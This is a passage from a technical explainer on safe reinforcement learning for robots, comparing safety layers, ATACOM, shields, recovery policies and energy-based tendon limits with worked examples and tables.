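A shield changes a policy's command only when the command appears dangerous. The safety layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) predicts a command's effect with a linear model and makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. Suppose a robot leans by 8°, its limit is 10°, and two motors with commands a₁ and a₂ add 2a₁ + a₂ degrees. Commands of 2 and 1 would bring the lean to 13°. The smallest correction changes them to 0.8 and 0.4, which bring the lean to 10°.

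The layer learns the numbers in this model from earlier movements made with arbitrary commands, which are the movements it should prevent on a real robot. Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the layer with ATACOM in simulated air hockey. The layer failed to learn the limits on joint speed properly, and it learned some other limits so strictly that they hindered the task. ATACOM, which was given the model in advance, learned better and had the smallest violations.

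Other shields replace the whole command. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) says that shields commonly choose a random safe action or switch to a fixed fallback controller, without considering which safe action is best for the task. The shield it proposes simulates the safe actions before choosing one, but works only for robots with a finite set of states and actions. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that most safe RL methods offer no hard guarantee.

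A recovery policy takes over for longer. When a walking robot leaves a region that the designer considers safe, the recovery policy steadies it and then hands control back. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that these takeovers can mislead the learning algorithm. Algorithms such as PPO assume that the policy being trained chose every action in their data. If that policy makes the robot lean too far forward and the recovery policy saves it, the algorithm may credit the lean with the reward that followed. The policy being trained can then learn to rely on the recovery policy. Recording which policy acted helps, provided the algorithm uses that information correctly.

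Both kinds of protection require knowing where danger begins and having a safe response that works from there. For a joint near its end stop, that response can be braking. A walking robot in mid-stride has no equivalent response, because switching off its motors would make it fall.

### Protecting people and objects

To slow down near people, a robot with a tendon-force limit still has to measure their distance and preferably their speed. Suppose a robot's hand moves at 1 m/s towards a person who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. If the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 0.65 m before the hand stops. At a hand speed of 0.25 m/s, the gap shrinks by only 0.26 m. A suitable limit would therefore reduce the hand's speed from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s as the person comes closer, so that the hand stops before contact, although the person can still walk into it.

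Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much ATACOM's performance depends on knowing the obstacles' speed. In their simulation, a simple hand-written controller, acting through ATACOM, steered a small robot across an area with moving obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 attempts with ten obstacles moving in circles in which the robot reached its target in time without a collision.

| Top speed of obstacles, compared with the robot | Exact speed known | Speed estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
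|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even with perfect measurements, the robot failed in 13% of attempts against the fastest obstacles, because they could outrun or surround it. ATACOM computes only one step ahead, so it doesn't stop the robot from entering a gap that is about to close. For a robot among people, this is a reason for low speeds as well as good sensors.

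*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends ATACOM to complicated shapes. It trains a network to estimate the distance from any point to the nearest surface of an object or a person, and uses that distance as a constraint. With this method, a mobile robot with arms could avoid a person while keeping a cup upright, or reach into a shelf. Errors in the learned distance carry over to the limit, so the designer has to add a margin.

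*FAITH* (2026) tests a learned filter on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The policy sends target joint positions 50 times a second, but a laser scanner measures the surroundings only ten times a second, so a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between scans. If the filter finds no safe command, it chooses the one with the least predicted harm, which is more useful than only reporting a failure. The paper offers no formal guarantee, and its hardware demonstrations include no collision statistics, so they show that the filter runs on a real humanoid but not how often it prevents an accident.

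A robot can also cause harm even when the proof holds. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proves that its learned components cannot override a separate check on the robot's commands, but adds that this is "not a certificate of physical safety". The check cannot cover a hazard that is missing from its model, such as a glass door that the sensors don't detect.

### What each method needs to know

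A fixed tension limit needs less than any of the other methods. It requires the strength of the cable, a margin for friction and a working force sensor, but not the robot's pose, its speed or the position of anything around it.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it can rule out, if that information is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tension limit | Cable strength, present tension | Pulling a cable beyond its strength |
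| ATACOM | Position and often speed, a model of the robot, a formula for each constraint | Leaving a permitted region, apart from small violations |
| Null-space learning | How each joint affects the higher-priority task | Disturbing that task |
| MPC before training | Position and speed, a complete model of the movement | Passing the point of no return |
| Shared Control Templates | The phases of the task, the position of the objects | Movements that don't belong to the task |
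| Shield or recovery policy | Where danger begins, a response that works from there | Entering the danger zone, if the response comes early enough |

A fixed limit is better when one measurable quantity causes the damage and its harmful value is the same in every state, as with a cable that snaps. It also suits robots that are hard to model, such as David's neck. A state-dependent limit is better when the danger depends on position, speed or surroundings. It suits industrial arms, which have known geometry and motors that follow commands closely. Shared Control Templates make sense for a robot that repeats a few known tasks, and a recovery policy makes sense for one that can fall but can reliably catch itself.

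Designers can also combine them. A tension limit could not keep the illustrative neck column described earlier from bending too far when the force alternated at its natural frequency. A limit on energy could. If the column behaves like a spring of 1,500 N/m carrying a 1 kg head, and 40 mm is the most it may bend, the rule is

½mv² + ½kx² ≤ ½k × (0.04 m)² = 1.2 joules

where x is the bend and v the speed of the head. The head may then move at up to 1.5 m/s when upright and 1.0 m/s at a bend of 30 mm. Once the energy reaches 1.2 joules, the software blocks any net pull in the direction of movement, so repeated pushes can no longer build up.

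This rule has to run in the fast control loop. With tensions between 10 N and 40 N, the net pull can reach 30 N. At 30 commands a second, that pull could add more than 1 joule of energy between commands. At 3,000 checks a second, it would add less than 0.02 joules between checks. The rule also depends on estimates of the head's position and speed, and a faulty length sensor could make both estimates wrong. A separate 40 N limit in the motor controller would still protect the tendons, because it uses only the force sensors.
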